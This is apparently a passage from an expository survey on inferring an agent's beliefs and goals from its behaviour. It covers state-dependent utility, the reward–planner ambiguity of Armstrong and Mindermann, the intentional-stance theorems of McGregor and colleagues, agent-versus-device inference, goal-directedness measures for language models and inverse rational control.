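The side bet measures belief only if the prize is worth the same to Ana whether the café is open or closed. Suppose the prize is money, which is worth 2 to her when the café is open, because she likes spending it there, and 1 when it is closed. If her belief that the café is open is 0.6, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her. A lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability *q* is worth *q* × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.6*q*. She is indifferent between the two when *q* is 0.75, so the observer will conclude that her belief is 0.75.

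In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him if she died. His choice therefore doesn't show that he thinks her chances are better than even.

More bets do not help if everything Ana cares about depends on the state in this way. For any other probabilities P′(*s*) that rule out the same states, we can define

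U′(a, s) = U(a, s) × P(s) / P′(s)

The product of probability and utility in each state is then unchanged, so every action has the same expected utility as before. Here are two descriptions of Ana related by this formula.

| Belief in "open" | Near café, if far one is open | Near café, if far one is closed | Far café, if open | Far café, if closed | Expected utility, near | Expected utility, far |
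|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 | 5 | 8 | −2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.25 | 3.125 | 10 | −1.25 | 5 | 5.5 |

Giving Ana new information doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either. If she sees lights in the windows, her belief rises to 0.931 in the first description and 0.871 in the second, but both still imply the same choice. Her willingness to give something up for the telephone call doesn't help, because what she gives up would also matter more in one state than in the other. Savage's axioms exclude the second description by requiring an outcome to have the same value in every state. This is an assumption about Ana's desires, and she could violate it without any of her choices looking odd.

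### Irrationality as another unknown

So far, we have assumed that Ana maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They call whatever turns Ana's reward function into a policy her "planner", which includes all her biases. The observer knows Ana's policy, meaning exactly what she would do in every state, and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

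Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy. The proof uses a planner, meaning a function from rewards to policies, that produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are. This ambiguity is worse than the ones researchers already knew about. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change an agent's preferences, so being unable to detect the doubling is harmless. If an agent is known to be rational, an observer can rule out many other reward functions by watching it in different environments. But if its rationality is unknown, the observer could watch it in every possible environment and still not know what it wants.

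This matters to anyone who wants to act on Ana's behalf. Suppose a helper has to choose between two cafés for her, and each might be worth anything from −1 to 1. Whichever one the helper picks, she may lose as much as 2 compared with the other. Tossing a coin reduces the largest expected loss to 1, the lowest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind: whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose on any reward function.

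Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual response to such a result, does not solve the problem, because three absurd explanations are always among the simplest. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

| Planner | Reward function | What it says about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit |
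| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants each of her actions for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

The shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit Ana's policy needs only a few more instructions to compute the policy and then repackage it as one of these three pairs. Each pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. Similarly, we can put a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. Ana then hates coffee and is thoroughly bad at avoiding it, which takes about as many words as saying that she likes coffee and is good at getting it.

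Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of a person would be much longer than the absurd ones, since it has to specify each bias and its strength. For example, people will offer more for a product after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a bias also varies between cultures, and even within one person from day to day. They leave this as a conjecture. Even if it were false, simplicity would be a poor guide, because the absurd explanations would be only a few instructions longer than the sensible one, and the exact number would depend on the programming language.

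### Adding assumptions or other evidence

People can judge one another's desires and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and get wrong. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could have learned them by observing behaviour alone. Their result is therefore a reason to state such assumptions openly, but it does not show how strong they need to be.

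The usual assumption is softmax choice, which misreads systematic mistakes as preferences. If Ana gives in to the smell of baking every morning, each repetition strengthens the wrong conclusion that she prefers the far café. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's models of particular biases avoid this, but only for biases the modeller has thought to include. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more flexible method that starts from softmax and adjusts the planner to fit the observed behaviour. They also consider treating biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where people evolved, but object that this would wrongly assume people want what evolution selects for.

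Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents*, infer beliefs and goals together by looking for combinations that make the observed actions as efficient as possible. The rationality of a plan is

R = exp(length of the shortest plan − length of the actual plan)

so a perfect plan scores 1 and every wasted step divides the score by about 2.7. Suppose someone walks straight to a locked door without taking the key. If she thinks that it is unlocked, this is the shortest route and scores 1. If she knows that it is locked, she should have fetched the key first, for a total of 9 steps. Going to the door, back for the key and to the door again takes 15, for a score of about 0.002. The observer concludes that she has a false belief.

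Assuming that Ana is rational rules out the explanations that she always picks the worst option or that she acts from fixed habit. It doesn't rule out the explanation that she wants each action for its own sake, since that would make her perfectly rational. Persiani and Hellström rule this out by giving the observer a list of possible goals, such as reaching a certain place or person, that doesn't include doing exactly what she did.

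Observers can also gather evidence about the planner separately. A chess player who loses a piece may have wanted to lose it or may have overlooked a threat. Asking her to find similar threats in other positions would help decide between these explanations, provided she was trying to answer correctly.

### A goal and a belief for every system

McGregor and colleagues keep the assumption of rationality but drop nearly all the others. They consider any system that takes inputs and produces outputs, and ask which beliefs and goals an observer could consistently attribute to it. The system's policy gives the probabilities of its next output after every possible history. The observer pairs this policy with a *teleo-environment*, an imagined world that responds to the system's actions with sensor readings and, at each step, either registers a success or doesn't. The system can't see whether it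 has succeeded.

A teleo-environment represents an agent's belief about how the world works and its desire for success to occur at least once. An observer may attribute it to a system if no other policy would have a higher probability of success in that environment. The real environment doesn't matter, because the agent may be wrong about it.

On this definition, every system has some goal and some beliefs. A stone acts optimally in a world where success never happens, since no other behaviour would give it a better chance. This attribution is trivial because it fits every other system equally well. So McGregor and colleagues also ask when a system's policy is the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment. They find that this holds for exactly the deterministic systems, those that never choose at random.

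*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the two-part proof. A policy that sometimes chooses at random is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. At least one of them must do at least as well as the average, so the random policy can't be the only best policy.

For the other half, they take any deterministic policy and build a world that tests for it. At each step, the sensor reading is random and success has a probability of 3/4. But once the system departs from the policy, success is impossible from the next step on. A system that follows the policy will therefore eventually succeed with probability 1. One that departs at the first step has one chance and succeeds with probability 3/4, while one that departs at the second has two chances and succeeds with probability 15/16. Because any sequence of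 readings may occur, any other policy has some chance of departing before its first success, so its probability of success is below 1.

The probability of success at each step has to be less than 1. Otherwise the system would be sure of succeeding at the first step, and nothing it did afterwards would matter.

The construction resembles the reward function that gives Ana 1 for whatever she does. It attributes to her the belief that all will be lost if she ever takes a different street. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever usefully explain a real agent, but their framework cannot rank it below a better one. The theorem does show that no special pattern in a system's behaviour makes it an agent in this sense, since a clockwork toy qualifies and a person who sometimes tosses a coin does not.

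### Updating as if one had not yet succeeded

The later beliefs attributed to an agent should also follow from the earlier ones. For this, McGregor and colleagues need value-laden filtering, the version of Bayes' rule that also assumes the agent has not yet succeeded.

In their example, which can be set out in a table, an agent has already succeeded with a probability of 0.9. If it has succeeded, it is in place X, where action A would bring a second success. If not, it is in place Y, which looks the same but where only action B brings success.

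| Next action | Succeeds at the first step | Fails at first, then succeeds | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Value-laden filtering rules out X, which makes B the right choice. If the observer instead counts only the first success and uses ordinary updating, the agent believes it is probably in X but nothing it does there makes any difference. The same behaviour therefore fits both an agent that is certain it is in Y and one that thinks Y is unlikely, so an observer couldn't tell which belief the agent had by watching it.

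The proof of the general result resembles the usual argument for the Bellman equation. Suppose an agent's policy was optimal at the start but, after some history without success, a different policy would do better. We could then build a policy that copies the original until that history occurs and switches to the better one afterwards. This policy would have a higher overall probability of success, so the original couldn't have been optimal.

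The absent-minded driver is a counterexample to this argument because he can't switch. In McGregor and colleagues' version, a motorway has endless identical exits and the driver wants to leave at the second. He has no memory, so he must turn off with the same probability *q* at every exit. He succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)*q*, which is highest, at 1/4, when *q* is 1/2. Once he has passed the first exit, the updated problem is to turn off now, and the best driver for that problem would always do so. This driver still turns off only half the time, because passing an exit has changed nothing in him. The best memoryless driver for the original problem is therefore not the best one for the updated problem.

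### Reading beliefs from a machine's internal states

An observer who can look inside the system has more evidence. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine with internal states, each of which produces a fixed output. They interpret the machine by assigning a belief state to each internal state. The interpretation is consistent if the belief changes according to Bayes' rule whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, and if there is a POMDP in which the output of every internal state is the optimal action for the belief assigned to it.

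Suppose a machine has three states. It starts in a state that outputs "look", then moves to one that outputs "go far" if it detects lights or one that outputs "go near" if it detects darkness. We can interpret the machine as Ana by assigning these states probabilities of 0.6, 0.871 and 0.158 that the café is open. The second and third probabilities follow from the first by Bayes' rule, given what the machine detects, and each state's output is the best action given its probability.

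However, 0.5, 0.818 and 0.111 would also pass both tests, with the same rewards and reliability of the lights. Looking inside the machine shows what it distinguishes but not how confident it is.

The tests do rule out some interpretations. A machine that stays in one state whatever it detects can't have beliefs that change, so we can interpret it only as an agent that thinks its inputs are uninformative. But the tests still allow trivial interpretations. If a machine's inputs fully determine its next state, we can say that it believes the outside world is an exact copy of itself, which changes just as it does, and that it gets a reward for doing whatever it in fact does in each state. Its "beliefs" then follow Bayes' rule and its outputs are optimal. As with behaviour, the observer needs some reason to prefer one consistent interpretation to another.

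### Agent or device?

A natural reason is that a good story should predict better than the alternatives. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn". An "agent" is a system that pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and calculates

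P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where *A* is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour and *D* is the average for the device descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table gives −ln *D* and −ln *A* for each path, so a lower number is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

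| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably device (0.92) |

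These verdicts are sensible. The third path shows that an agent needn't be efficient, since only something trying to reach that balloon would be likely to get there at all. The fifth path required the extra assumption that agents occasionally change goals. Without it, the agent score was 92.1 and the triangle looked like a device. This assumption is the closest the test comes to including intention, because it implies that an agent keeps its goal most of the time.

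The empty goal of "doing exactly this" can't be inferred here because it isn't one of the four goals considered. In the general theory, Orseau and colleagues allow every goal a computer program can express, but give longer programs less weight. The program for an empty goal has to specify all the behaviour it explains, so it has no advantage over a device description. This seems to answer McGregor and colleagues' objection that any deterministic behaviour is optimal for something.

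Orseau and colleagues' preference for simplicity works because they have already made an assumption about rationality. They allow only one kind of planner, which takes the best action apart from random mistakes, so they never consider a triangle that hates a balloon and is bad at avoiding it. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's, which is that simplicity doesn't help without such an assumption.

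Another difficulty for the general theory is that the possible devices include a program that plans, so any agent is also a device with a planner built in. The agent description's advantage over the device description can therefore never exceed the length of a planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to slow programs, which would count against a device that had to plan at every step. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends on how the observer weighs program length against running time. Orseau and colleagues accept this and present agency as relative to an observer.

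### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Other researchers measure how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a utility function as given and calculates how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues this utility than by guessing at random. In a Markov decision process, this amounts to finding the value of β for which softmax choice best predicts the system's behaviour.

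Suppose the near café is worth 5 to Ana and the far one 4, and she goes to the near one on eight mornings in ten. Softmax fits best with β = 1.39, which gives the near café a probability of 0.8. The log probability it gives to her choices averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so her score is 0.19. Her score would be 0.69, the highest possible with two options, if she always went to the near café, and 0 if she went to each equally often.

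The definition uses the most random policy for every attainable level of expected utility, including the lowest. Ana would therefore also score 0.69 if she always went to the worse café. That is reasonable for a measure of how systematically her behaviour depends on the utilities, but the score alone doesn't distinguish a desire from its opposite.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. In one example, a mouse may be looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The 2024 measure gives every such mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes all behaviours equally directed at the cheese, but the score seems right as a measure of evidence, because the mouse's movements in this maze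 are no evidence either way about whether it is looking for cheese.

The people who judged the food-truck student chose from a short list of goals, so they never had to decide whether he wanted Mexican food in general, one particular dish or just something spicy. Rajcic and Søgaard raise an objection about such distinctions that is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. Swapping the cheese for something else would distinguish between some of these goals, but we can always describe others that fit everything the mouse has done so far. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Some models still fit much better than others.

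A low score may also mean that a system lacks ability rather than motivation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring ability independently. Their measure is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

In one task, a language model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate a block's height, and its errors show how tall a tower it could build if it tried. If random towers average 15 centimetres and the model could reach 18 but only reaches 17, its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over random.

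Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. They often took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Testing height estimation separately provides the kind of evidence about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem requires. The comparison relies on the models doing their best in the separate test, since a model that was careless in both would appear fully goal-directed. The method also takes the goal from the instructions, so it doesn't show what else a model might be pursuing.

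In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) take an agent's beliefs into account when judging its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate grids towards a goal square. The model was given the whole grid but might still represent it wrongly. They therefore trained a small neural network to work out, from the model's internal activity, where the model represented itself, the goal and the walls. They then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the resulting map.

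On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from false beliefs and not from a lack of interest in the goal. But the decoded map was a worse guide to the model's moves overall, since about 87 per cent of them were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. Some wrong moves would be right by chance on any inaccurate map, so the 57.9 per cent should be compared with the result for maps decoded from other grids. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity at single layers, its choices didn't change, so it is unclear whether the decoded information guides those choices.

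Another experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate belief from desire even in a simple world. They put a key in a grid that had no door. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. Perhaps the model wanted the key, or perhaps it believed it might need it. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which is compatible with either explanation. One could test the second explanation by telling the model that the key is useless.

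### Checking inferred beliefs against neural activity

Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals, which can't describe their beliefs. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, propose a method called inverse rational control. It assumes that an animal acts rationally on its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The researcher writes down a family of POMDPs that differ in their rewards and in the animal's assumptions about how the world changes and how reliable its senses are. For each POMDP, a computer finds the best policy and calculates how likely the animal's actions are under that policy, given what the animal could observe. The researcher keeps the POMDP that makes the actions most likely.

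For Ana, this would mean recording many mornings and fitting her starting belief, how reliable a sign she thinks the lights are, how much she values the coffee and how much she dislikes stopping to look. Unlike Choi and Kim's method, this approach doesn't assume that her model of the world is correct. If she thinks the staff never leave the lights on overnight, she will go to the far café whenever she sees the lights on, even if she started out almost certain it was closed.

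The fitted POMDP also implies what the animal believes at each moment. The researcher can use one part of the data to find neural activity that tracks these beliefs, then check in the rest whether that activity changes as the beliefs do in the POMDP. This check can fail, because a belief that fits the animal's actions need not correspond to anything in its brain.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. An agent controlled by an artificial neural network moved between two boxes in which food appeared and disappeared out of sight. Its assumptions about the boxes were wrong, so it foraged less well than it could have. The method recovered both its assumptions and its rewards, and the beliefs it inferred matched the network's activity. This shows that the method works when the agent belongs to the family of POMDPs the researcher has chosen. A living animal may not belong to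 that family, and the method would then return the closest member even if it described the animal poorly.

Neural evidence doesn't solve the problem of state-dependent stakes. The two descriptions of Ana, with beliefs of 0.75 and 0.6, differ by a factor of two in the odds that the café is open, and that factor stays the same whatever she observes. Any neural activity that tracks one belief therefore tracks the other equally well. To choose between them, an experimenter needs a reward that plausibly matters equally in every state, such as food for an animal whose hunger has nothing to do with which box is full.
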